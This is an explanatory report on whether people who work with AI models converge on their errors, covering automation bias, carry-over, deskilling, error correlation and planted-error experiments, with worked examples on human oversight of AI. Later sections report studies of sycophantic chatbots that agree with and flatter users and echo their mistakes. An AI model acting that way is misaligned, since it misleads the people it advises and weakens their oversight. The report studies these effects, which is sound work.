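# Does working with AI make people repeat its errors?

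## What would it mean to converge on a model's errors?

People now make many judgments with an AI model's opinion in front of them, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a piece of code is safe to run. Often the same person is also responsible for checking the model. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, for example, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had raters from an online work platform decide whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse. Three raters judged each task, and their most common answer counted as the panel's. Without help, the panels were right on 89.7% of the unsafe tasks that came with a detailed plan. Panels of other raters, who first saw up to three candidate answers from the language model Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale, were right on 81.2%. On safe plans, the panels with help did better than those without.

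The comparison is weak because only 11 people judged the robot tasks unassisted, and the records do not establish that people were randomly assigned to work with or without the model. But it illustrates a common worry about human oversight of AI, in which people check a system's outputs or conduct and have the ability and authority to correct it. A reviewer who shares the system's mistakes cannot catch them, however conscientious the reviewer is. Laws and company procedures that put a person in charge of checking a model are based on the assumption that the person will sometimes see what the model missed.

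Whether working with AI wears that ability away is an empirical question. At least four different effects fit that description, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

### Four effects that look alike

Suppose a model is reliable except that it wrongly approves every robot plan that leaves a hot appliance unattended. A rater who would have rejected such a plan on her own sees the model's answer and approves the plan. Psychologists call it automation bias when a person accepts a machine's wrong output, or misses a problem the machine fails to flag, and could have done better alone. Anchoring is a related tendency to adjust too little from the first value or answer one sees.

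A person converges on a model's error only if they could have done better alone. A rater who would have made the same mistake without the advice has not followed the model. To establish the effect, researchers need to have comparable people judge the same cases with and without the advice, and to look separately at the cases where the model is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared unassisted raters with raters who received several forms of assistance. Where the model was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgments together had a little under half the baseline odds of labelling an item correctly. Raters who saw only its overall judgment also did worse than the baseline, but that difference could have been due to chance.

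In this report, carry-over means that a person keeps making a model's error after they stop using the model. The same rater would show carry-over if, working alone a week later, she approved plans that leave the stove on and had not done so before she used the model. Unlike *following*, which requires a wrong answer on the screen, carry-over can be seen only when the person works without the model, on new cases that resemble the ones it got wrong. *AI In Dental Education* warns of a similar problem, "mis-skilling", in which students absorb faulty patterns of reasoning from AI outputs that they never verified. It lists "repeated reproduction of AI-generated errors in independent reasoning" among the signs.

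A rater might instead be worse at the job after six months with the model. She misses unattended stoves, but also bleach next to food, which the model would have flagged every time. This is deskilling, a fall in unaided performance after a period of using AI, whether or not the new errors match the model's. Evidence for it comes from measuring people's unaided accuracy before and after they use AI, and comparing the change with that of people who did not use AI over the same months. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnostic work, treats loss of unassisted skill separately from automation bias. This makes sense because a bad suggestion can mislead a doctor on her first day with the software, before she has lost any skill. A doctor whose skill has faded may also do well as long as the software is running and right.

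Homogenization is a rise in the similarity of different people's outputs, so it can't be seen in one person's work. If the raters had to write down why they refused each plan, and all of them drafted with the same model, their explanations might become more alike without any of them being wrong. Many of the outputs researchers examine for this effect, such as stories and essays, have no right answer. To establish homogenization, researchers have to compare how similar the outputs are among people who used the model with how similar they are among people who did not.

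One effect may well lead to another, since someone who follows advice all day gets little practice and may lose skill as a result. But a study can find that essays have become more uniform without finding that they share errors, or that doctors have become less skilled without finding that they think like the software.

### Agreement and shared error

How often people agree with a model, or change their answers towards it, doesn't tell us much about whether they are converging on its errors, because people also move towards its correct answers. A rater who accepts the model's corrections will agree with it more than before, whether those corrections are right or wrong.

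Oversight depends on error correlation, which is how much more often two judges are wrong on the same cases than chance would produce. Suppose a model judges 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 100 wrong, while a reviewer working alone gets 200 wrong. If her errors are independent of the model's, she will be wrong on a fifth of the cases the model got wrong, so both will be wrong on 20. Now suppose instead that 80 of her 200 errors are on cases the model got wrong. In the table, the number before each arrow is for the independent reviewer, and the number after it is for the reviewer whose errors overlap more with the model's.

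| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 720 → 780 | 80 → 20 | 800 |
| Reviewer wrong | 180 → 120 | 20 → 80 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The reviewer is right on 800 cases either way, so a manager who tested her accuracy would notice no change. But on a yes-or-no question, whenever she and the model are both wrong, they give the same answer and she confirms its mistake. She used to confirm 20 of the model's errors and now confirms 80.

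The phi coefficient summarizes the table in a single number. It is the ordinary correlation between the two judges' scores, where a wrong answer scores 1 and a right one scores 0. It equals the number of cases both get wrong times the number both get right, minus the product of the other two cells, all divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. For the overlapping reviewer this gives (80 × 780 − 20 × 120) / √(100 × 900 × 200 × 800) = 60,000 / 120,000 = 0.5. For the independent reviewer it gives 0. Shi and colleagues also use a simpler measure, excess joint error, which is the share of cases both get wrong minus the share expected if their errors were independent. For the overlapping reviewer, that is 8% minus 2%, or 6 percentage points.

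Their own results are surprisingly close to this invented example. Over all 3,957 questions, in eight sets of tasks, panels scored 62.5% without help and 61.7% with Sonnet's candidate answers. On the questions Sonnet got wrong on its own, the panels' accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. On the questions Sonnet got right, panels with help did 7.3 points better. These figures imply that panel and model were both wrong on about 22% of questions without help and about 28% with it. The correlation between their errors rose from roughly 0.39 without help to 0.62 with it, although overall accuracy differed by less than a point.

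Random assignment has not been established for these figures either. The candidate answers on a rater's screen also sometimes differed from the answer Sonnet gave by itself, so the figures measure overlap with the errors the model tends to make, which is not quite the same as deference to what the rater had just read.

Correlation also has a weakness as a measure, because it can rise slightly when a reviewer learns from the model without adopting more of its errors. Suppose the independent reviewer starts to consult the model and avoids half of the 180 mistakes she used to make where it was right, while still catching 80 of its 100 errors. Her agreement with the model rises from 740 cases to 830, and her total mistakes fall from 200 to 110. Yet the error correlation rises from 0 to about 0.10, because the 20 model errors she misses are now a larger share of her mistakes. The correlation should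 therefore be read alongside the share of the model's errors that she catches, which stays at 80% in this case but falls from 80% to 20% in the harmful one.

People's errors can correlate with a model's even without its advice, because some cases are hard for everybody and people and models draw on much the same public record. Zero is therefore not the natural baseline for measuring convergence. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the errors of people and language models correlate positively in real forecasting data. In Shi and colleagues' study, the unassisted raters saw no advice on the platform, yet their panels' errors correlated with Sonnet's at about 0.39 (though nobody knows what the raters looked up elsewhere). The overlap varies by task. In one dataset in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people and the AI disagreed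 on 60% of items and their errors hardly overlapped.

People converge on a model's errors if, where the model is wrong, they are wrong more often than they would have been without it. Only a comparison with people working without the model can show this, so a correlation between people's errors and the model's is not evidence of convergence on its own.

### Why groups of judges need independence

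The case for a second reader, a committee or a panel of reviewers rests on a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If every member of a group has the same better-than-even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the members err independently, then a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty. If their errors are not independent, this is no longer guaranteed, and a large group can be little more reliable than one of its members.

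How reassuring agreement should be also depends on whether the advisers are independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the chance that a unanimous panel of K independent advisers is right as 1/(1 + (q/p)^K), where p is each adviser's chance of being right and q is 1 − p. Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time are right about 93% of the time when all three agree. If the three always give the same answer as one another, the second and third add no information and their agreement is right 70% of the time, though a unanimous answer looks the same from either panel.

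For estimates and probabilities, the mechanism is averaging. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) explains that partly independent errors cancel in an average, while the information the judges share survives. He defines diversity as weak correlation between errors, not as a wide spread of opinions, which may only reflect that some members of the crowd are badly wrong. He also cites work on human crowds in which groups with less correlated judgments were more accurate, even after allowing for how good the individual members were.

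How much does a given correlation cost? Suppose that n judges make errors of the same typical size, with variance s², and that every pair of them has error correlation r. The variance of their average error is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. If m fully independent judges averaged their answers, the variance would be s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

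With 100 judges, m is about 9 when r = 0.1 and about 1.3 when r = 0.77. Recruiting more judges hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r. A crowd of any size is therefore worth at most ten independent judges at a correlation of 0.1, and about 1.3 at 0.77. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people in the same household or town tend to give similar answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to panels of language models and found that nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

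The formula is an approximation that treats all pairs of judges as equally correlated. It measures how much of their error averages out, not how accurate each judge is, so one excellent judge may still beat nine independent mediocre ones. But it shows a loss that individual test scores would not reveal. If 100 reviewers start to consult the same model, each may become more accurate even though the group is now worth fewer independent opinions.

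One judge can be less accurate than another but more independent. Among the judges that Shi and colleagues compared, people working alone were less accurate overall than either Sonnet or Google's model Gemini. But on seven of the eight sets of tasks, the human panels corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, which made them the better check on Sonnet.

### When copying the model is the better policy

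It can still be right to follow a model. The reviewer in the example is wrong on 200 cases and the model on 100. If her answer is final and she cannot tell which of their disagreements the model got wrong, she would halve the number of errors by always copying it. Refusing to copy it would be underreliance, which means giving the model's advice less weight than its accuracy and novelty justify, while overreliance means giving it more. But if she copies the model, its 100 errors all pass, and nobody is in a position to notice them.

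Copying the model makes more sense as the model improves. Suppose the model is wrong on only 10 cases in 1,000 and the reviewer is still wrong on 200. If she copies it, her errors fall from 200 to 10. If she judges independently, she will disagree with it on 206 cases and be right in only 8 of them. An organisation may reasonably decide that it has better uses for its staff than investigating 206 disagreements to find 8 model errors, though it may decide otherwise if each of the 8 is a patient with an untreated cancer.

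The benefit of a reviewer's independence therefore depends on what happens after a disagreement. Suppose an arbiter correctly settles every case on which the model and reviewer differ. In the original example, where the model is wrong on 100 cases, the independent reviewer sends the arbiter 260 disagreements, and 20 errors remain. The overlapping reviewer sends 140, and 80 errors remain. The reviewer who copies the model sends none, and all 100 errors remain.

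Real arbiters fall well short of perfect. In Shi and colleagues' data, a perfect arbiter would have raised accuracy to 78.0%, from 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tried to build one from information they would have in practice, such as how confident the model and the raters were. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and pairing, even the best-performing rule for each averaged 0.3 percentage points below using the better of the two sources. This is a serious point in favour of copying, at least for now, because independent errors don't improve decisions unless someone can act on them. The point is weaker where disagreement can trigger a slower, more reliable check, such as a biopsy, a software test or a second look at the source documents.

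People also go wrong when they treat agreement with a model as confirmation. Correlation neglect means treating two sources that share evidence as independent, which counts the shared evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calculates the effect on accuracy. A source's precision is the inverse of the variance of its errors, and T is the combined precision of prior knowledge, the person's evidence and the model's evidence. If the person neglects the overlap, the expected squared error is 1/T + 2λa/T², where a is the model's precision and λ measures how far the model's evidence overlaps with the person's.

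If prior knowledge has a precision of 1 and the person and the model have 4 each, either alone has an expected squared error of 1/5, or 0.20. With no overlap (λ = 0), consulting the model reduces the person's error to 1/9, about 0.11. With complete overlap (λ = 1), her error is 1/9 + 8/81, about 0.21, slightly worse than if she had not consulted it. The break-even point is λ = 0.9, so in this example consulting the model helps over most of the range, even for someone who neglects the overlap. The benefit need not grow as models improve, though. In the theoretical model of *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a perfectly rational person is never worse off for hearing the AI's advice, but for someone who neglects correlation, a more capable AI can lower accuracy when overlap is high, because it supplies more evidence to count twice.

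Anyone who reads the reviewer's reports can make the same mistake. When her errors were independent of the model's, the two agreed on 740 cases, of which 20 (2.7%) were wrong. Once 80 of her errors overlap with the model's, they agree on 860 cases, of which 80 (9.3%) are wrong. The supervisor therefore sees them agree more often, even though the answers they agree on are less reliable.

### What an ideal study would measure

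In an ideal study, participants would first judge a set of cases alone, before they had used the model. The researchers would score their answers against a key that doesn't come from an AI model. They would then randomly assign each person to work with or without the model for weeks, so that habits have time to form. During that period, the people with the model would also judge some cases without its advice. Everyone would then judge new cases alone, once soon after the period ends and again some time later.

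The group without AI is needed because people's performance can change for other reasons. They practise, they get tired, and the mix of cases shifts with the season. Sánchez treats before-and-after comparisons as only a "signal" because they are open to confounding, and recommends measuring clinicians' assisted and unassisted performance directly.

Researchers need to score each case separately, with a table like the reviewer's for every person at every stage, because averages would blur effects that have very different consequences. If the reviewer's unaided errors rise from 200 to 300 but are unrelated to the model's, 30 model errors get past her instead of 20. This is deskilling, and it is harmful, but 30 is far fewer than the 80 that get past her when her errors converge on the model's. To measure homogenization, the researchers would have to compare participants' work with one another's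 as well as with the model's.

A person and a model may still fail on the same case because it is hard. To account for this, a study could randomly assign people to work with one of two versions of the model that make errors on different cases. Carry-over would then mean that people's later errors resemble those of the version they used more than those of the other version.

Such a study would have to be large, because a participant who judges 200 cases with a model that is wrong 5% of the time sees only ten errors, too few to tell us much about one person. Researchers can plant extra errors, but these may be easier or harder to spot than the model's own.

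Details of data handling can also reverse a result. Shi and colleagues found that, on one set of tasks, older data had given their unassisted panels about seven answers per question and their assisted panels about three. Larger panels vote more accurately, and this alone had reversed the apparent effect of the assistance. On another set, their software had silently discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of their formatting, but almost none of the answers from one of the assisted groups. They corrected both problems. Their design still has no before-and-after comparison. Within each set of tasks, a rater worked either with help or without it, and nobody tested the raters again after the help stopped.

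## How much do people follow a model that is wrong?

Following wrong advice is easier to study than the other three effects, because researchers can make a model give a wrong answer and see who accepts it. In these experiments, people who ask a model for help accept most of its errors. But in many other studies, people reject so much good advice that they do worse than the model alone.

### How advice enters a judgment

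Suppose an insurance assessor is pricing storm damage to a roof, and a model suggests £12,000. She may anchor on that figure and adjust it too little. She may also not climb the ladder to check the far side of the roof, because the question already seems to have an answer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes overreliance in much this way, with people treating a suggestion as a strong guideline and not looking for more information.

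People tend to check an automated aid less as experience leads them to trust it. If a model's last thirty estimates were accurate, an assessor has less reason to check the next one. People may therefore be least prepared for errors when they use the most reliable tools.

Or she may choose to defer because she knows the model's estimates are usually closer than hers and she has forty roofs to price by Friday. That can be a sound decision. An anchored assessor doesn't choose to defer, and she may honestly report that she made up her own mind.

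Any of these can produce automation bias, whether the assessor accepts a wrong price or misses a cracked chimney that isn't on the model's list of damage. Her final report alone doesn't show which of them caused the error.

### Measuring the pull of advice

Psychologists usually study advice by asking people for an estimate, showing them someone else's, and then asking for a final answer. They calculate the weight on advice as

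weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If the assessor first wrote down £8,000, saw the model's £12,000 and settled on £9,000, her weight on the advice was 1,000/4,000, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure. When the answers are categories, such as "approve" and "refuse", there is no distance to measure, so researchers often use the share of cases in which people drop their first answer for the model's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this the switch fraction.

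When the adviser is human, people typically move only about a third of the way toward the adviser's answer, even when they would do better to move halfway. This is called egocentric discounting. According to *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), how much people discount advice depends on how much they already know, how unsure they are, how expert the adviser seems and what is at stake.

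The weight on advice doesn't show whether the advice was correct. If the damage really came to £8,000, following the model led the assessor into an error. If it came to £12,000, the advice was exactly right and she moved only a quarter of the way towards it. Her weight is 0.25 in both cases, and an average over many cases mixes good advice with bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore uses two measures from signal detection, the study of how well people tell signals from noise. The hit rate is how often people follow correct advice, and the false alarm rate is how often they follow incorrect advice. The false alarm rate matters more for oversight, provided there is an unaided group to compare it with.

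### Experiments with planted errors

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. The experiments used versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

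In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale. Those with access opened the chat on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

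The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its planted errors were the same mistakes that the test tempts people into, and the people working alone got 54.2% of the questions wrong without any help. Accuracy is a fairer guide:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Wrong advice thus made people miss about 14 of every 46 questions they would otherwise have got right, or a little under a third. Shaw and Nave assigned both the chatbot and its errors at random, so this is good evidence that people converged on the model's errors. The effect was probably larger on the questions where people opened the chat. In the second experiment, people without a time limit scored 46.9% when they had to answer alone. Those in this group who consulted the chatbot at least twice scored 20.4% when it was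 wrong. This comparison is weaker evidence because people chose how often to consult the chatbot.

Average scores alone would have hidden all this. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people with access to it were still right on about 51% of questions overall, compared with 45.8% for people without it, because its right answers helped more people than its wrong answers misled.

People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot happened to give them more wrong answers.

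Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time. They overrode it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overrode it but still answered wrongly the other 7.1%. These figures don't measure how much people thought about the chatbot's answer. A participant who worked through its rationale and found it convincing counts as surrendering, just like one who copied the answer without thinking about it.

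### What incentives and feedback change

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after every question whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, rejection of its wrong answers rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2%, up from 87.6%), so the incentives and feedback led them to judge its advice more carefully, rather than just making them more suspicious.

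But the incentives also made people better at the test. On the one question that each participant had to answer without the chatbot, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 64.2%. On questions where the chatbot was wrong, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Wrong advice therefore reduced the number of correct answers by about 28% without the incentives and about 29% with them. These two percentages are rough because the unaided scores rest on a single question per person, but they give no sign that motivated people lost a smaller share of their correct answers to bad advice. The experiment also combined money with feedback, so it can't show which of the two caused these changes.

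Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested financial incentives without feedback. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers picked details that a language model was unlikely to know, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

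In the fourth of these experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 28% of the questions right, declined to answer 32%, and got 40% wrong. People who could ask the AI got 11% right, declined 2%, and got 87% wrong. When they won or lost 10 cents per answer, people with the AI available did slightly better, getting 16% right and declining 8%. The results were much the same in the last experiment, where the advice appeared without anyone asking for it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the AI raised it from about 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake.

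One likely reason the damage was so much greater than in Shaw and Nave's experiments is that people can check the price of a ball by doing the sum, but they can't work out the colour of a uniform by reasoning. The film questions were also an extreme case, because people rarely keep using a tool that is almost always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. If they do, that would be a serious loss for oversight, because a reviewer who admits that she doesn't know can pass the case to someone who does.

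### People also reject good advice

Older research seems to conflict with this. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Nearly all of these systems were in use before chatbots became common, and in more than 95% of them a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is roughly the gap between two groups in standard deviations) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

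When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate at each. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI at classifying pictures of birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

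In the hotel study, the AI was right on 73 of every hundred reviews, and the people it assisted were right on 69. They must have changed 4 more of its answers from right to wrong than they corrected, so they would have done better to copy it. That is a sign of underreliance, but it does not mean that they caught the AI's errors. They would score 69% if, for example, they corrected 5 of its 27 errors and changed 9 of its 73 right answers to wrong ones, which would leave 22 errors uncorrected.

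The same pattern has persisted since generative AI arrived. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 420 newer papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 effects allow the second comparison. The human checks on the agents' work were also small, and the studies vary so much that neither average is a good guide to any particular workplace.

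The same person can overrely and underrely on AI, accepting most of a model's errors while rejecting much of its correct advice. Both happen because the person doesn't know which advice is correct. Some radiologists underrely overall, giving an AI's reading too little weight.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect is another way to misuse a model's advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a doctor who weighs key test results alongside an AI's recommendation without realising that the recommendation already reflects them.

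*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, published in November 2026, turns this into a theory of when advice helps. A person and an AI each have a set of cues about a yes-or-no question, and each cue shifts the odds towards one answer. The theory describes the situation with four quantities:

- Capability is the total strength of a judge's cues. A judge with capability t is right with probability Φ(√(t/2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.
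- Overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.
- Awareness is how much of that overlap she allows for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).
- Trust is a multiplier on the AI's evidence. At 1 she takes it at full strength, and below 1 she discounts it.

A person with full awareness and full trust combines the evidence perfectly. Someone with no awareness simply adds the AI's evidence to her own. If she also trusts the AI fully, and their capabilities are h and a, she is right with probability

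Φ( (h + a) / √(2(h + a + 2λa)) )

The term 2λa comes from the double-counting, and it always lowers her accuracy.

Suppose a person has capability 1, an AI has capability 0.3, and she already has all the AI's cues (λ = 1). Alone, she is right 76.0% of the time and the AI 65.1%. She should ignore the AI, because it has no information she lacks. If she adds its evidence to her own instead, the formula puts her accuracy at Φ(1.3/√3.8), or 74.8%. If their cues did not overlap at all, adding the AI's evidence would raise her accuracy to 79.0%.

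The loss of 1.2 points is the net result of two larger changes. The theory implies that her accuracy falls from about 56% to about 42% on the cases the AI gets wrong, and rises from about 87% to 92% on the cases it gets right. She considers all the evidence but counts some of it twice, so she shares more of the AI's errors without deferring to it.

The theory divides situations into three kinds: the person is most accurate alone, the person is most accurate with the AI's help, or the AI is most accurate alone. For a person who is right 76.0% of the time alone, is unaware of the overlap and trusts the AI fully, the boundaries between these depend on the AI's own accuracy as follows.

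| Overlap | Person alone is best if the AI scores | Person with AI is best if the AI scores | AI alone is best if it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (never) | below 81.6% | above 81.6% |
| 0.7 | below 67.3% | 67.3% to 78.8% | above 78.8% |
| 0.9 | below 73.6% | 73.6% to 76.8% | above 76.8% |

As the overlap grows, the range in which it helps to combine the two shrinks from both ends. In the worked case above, a person who distrusted the AI and gave its evidence only half its strength would score 75.6% instead of 74.8%, because she would double-count less. But distrust also wastes the advice of a strong AI, so the AI doesn't need to be as strong to do better alone.

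*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* uses data from ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from GPT-4o or the smaller model Llama-3.1-8b. It analyzes the workers who answered first without help and then again after talking with the model. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, but they gave the AI's evidence only about 0.285 of the weight that a perfectly rational person would have given it.

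When a worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the worker ended up with GPT-4o's answer about 70% of the time. A simulated rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right chose GPT-4o's answer about 92% of the time, and would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. With Llama, the same rule did slightly worse than the real workers, perhaps because the workers could read Llama's reasoning and see where it was weak.

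The estimate of 0.285 probably overstates how stubborn the workers were. The analysis measures the strength of the AI's evidence by its success rate over up to 50 attempts at each question, but a worker saw only one conversation and could not know that rate. ChatBench also gives little evidence that double-counting is a danger in practice. The estimated overlap was about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and at the workers' level of trust, advice would start to harm them only if the overlap exceeded 0.86. The data also rule out the possibility that workers ignored the overlap completely. The danger may be greater when a person and a model work from the same file, as a doctor and a diagnostic system often do.

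### Agreement that brings people closer to the truth

People who consult the same model may also come to agree more with one another, which isn't necessarily a bad sign. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included estimating a tax bill, dividing money with a stranger and choosing investments. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before making their final choice, and for others they chose right away.

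As the researchers expected, the chatbot was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with users and flatter them. It made 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. The researchers surveyed 249 experts, and 82.3% predicted that the conversations would drive people with opposite leanings further apart, but the gap between them narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the narrowing mostly disappeared, but people did not end up further apart than those who had no chatbot.

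People's answers converged here, but not on an error. Suppose a tax bill is really $9,000, and that without a chatbot one person would say $6,000 and another $13,000. If they say $8,000 and $10,500 after talking to it, the gap between them has shrunk because both have moved towards the truth. The gap might have shrunk just as much if the chatbot had persuaded them both that the bill was about $12,000, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing the right answer. On the tasks that had a right answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, and people with opposite leanings moved closer together when it mentioned a number near the correct answer, so they were most likely learning something from it.

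However, the improvement is an average, so it doesn't show what happened when the chatbot gave bad information. Many of the decisions, such as how much to give a stranger, also have no right answer.

### When the model repeats the person's mistake

Errors can also start with the person instead of the model. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submit a final version. The researchers compared the rankings with expert rankings that GPT-4o had not been given.

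On average, a person's first list included about 2.2 items that the experts would have left out. For each additional wrong item on that list, the assistant's recommendation contained about 0.26 more wrong items. The final ranking was worse when the assistant repeated a larger share of the person's errors. People who started with poor rankings were therefore likely to get poor advice, although they had the most to gain from good advice.

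Nobody assigned the first rankings at random, so some of this overlap may arise because people and models find the same wrong items plausible. But results from a training video suggest that some copying also occurred. The video taught some participants to keep their own assumptions out of their prompts and to ask for criticism. The assistant was then much less likely to put these participants' wrong items in the same positions as they had than it was for participants who received general advice on prompting. The training did not reduce the share of wrong items that the assistant repeated somewhere in its list.

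A model can also move towards a person's view when there is no mistake to copy. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how much of a £97 prize they would give to charity if they won it. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 the question directly, it gave away the whole £97 in all 20 attempts. In conversation with participants, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their final donations did not differ significantly whether they had talked to the AI, to another person or to nobody.

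A reviewer and a model can therefore agree because the model has changed its answer to match hers, rather than the reverse. If she tells it that a roof looks like £8,000 of damage and it replies that £8,000 seems about right, she may take this for a second opinion when it largely repeats her own.

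## Do people keep making the model's errors after it is gone?

If a reviewer follows a model only while its answer is on the screen, her employer can get her independent opinion by hiding the answer. That won't work if she has learned the model's mistakes, because she will make them on her own, even on cases the model was never given. In several short experiments, people kept making an AI's errors on new cases right after researchers took the AI away. None of these experiments tested people again days or weeks later.

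### An AI with one fault

Vicente and Matute (2023) ran the most direct test in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. They showed people pictures of 2,500 dark and light cells, each picture representing a patient's tissue sample, and asked whether the patient had an invented disease. A dark majority meant disease for about half the participants, and a light majority did for the rest. The mixtures ranged from 80% dark to 80% light, and everyone had to get at least five out of six practice samples right.

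Some participants then worked with a fictitious AI, which placed a "positive" or "negative" label above each sample. In the first two experiments, it labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly and got the other ten wrong, all of which were 40% dark and 60% light. The first ten labels were all correct, so people had time to start trusting them.

In the first experiment, 169 psychology students worked either with the AI or without it. In the second, 199 people recruited online did the same, and then everyone judged 25 new samples without the AI. In the third, 197 people judged one set of 40 samples with the AI and another 40 without it, with the order of the two sets chosen at random. The table shows the share of the 40%-dark samples that people got wrong.

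| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1: with AI | 19% | |
| 1: alone | 6% | |
| 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

(In their text, Vicente and Matute give slightly higher averages for the first experiment, 2.21 and 0.69 errors out of ten.)

In the second experiment, the AI added 29 percentage points to people's error rate on these samples while they worked with it, and 13 of those points, a little under half, remained after it was gone. In the third experiment, the errors hardly fell once the AI was gone, and the small drop could have been due to chance. People now working alone made nearly as many of the AI's errors as the other group, who could see its wrong labels at the time. It is hard to say why so much more of the effect carried over in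 this experiment, because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the samples instead of a sixth, and the length of the phases and the instructions had also changed.

Doing the task alone first did not protect people from the AI's errors, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. Those who started alone got 93% of the critical samples right, but only 63% once the AI's labels appeared.

The errors were also specific to one kind of sample. On every other kind that had a right answer, people who no longer had the AI's help were wrong at most 5% of the time. If they had been tired or had generally lost the skill, they should have made more mistakes on the other samples too, particularly those that were 60% dark, which were just as close to an even split.

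The averages probably hide large differences between people. In the unaided phase of the second experiment, individual error rates had a mean of 18% and a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. This suggests that many people made few or none of these errors, while a minority made most of them.

### What people had learned

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People who had stopped looking closely at the samples may have needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from the labels.

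The AI's labels followed a rule that people could learn. Suppose that a sample is positive for disease when most of it is dark. The AI labeled every sample positive if it was at least 40% dark and negative if it was 30% dark or less. Its labels were consistent, but they put the boundary at around 35% instead of 50%. A person who trusted the labels more than her own eyes could easily conclude that samples that looked slightly too light for disease were positive.

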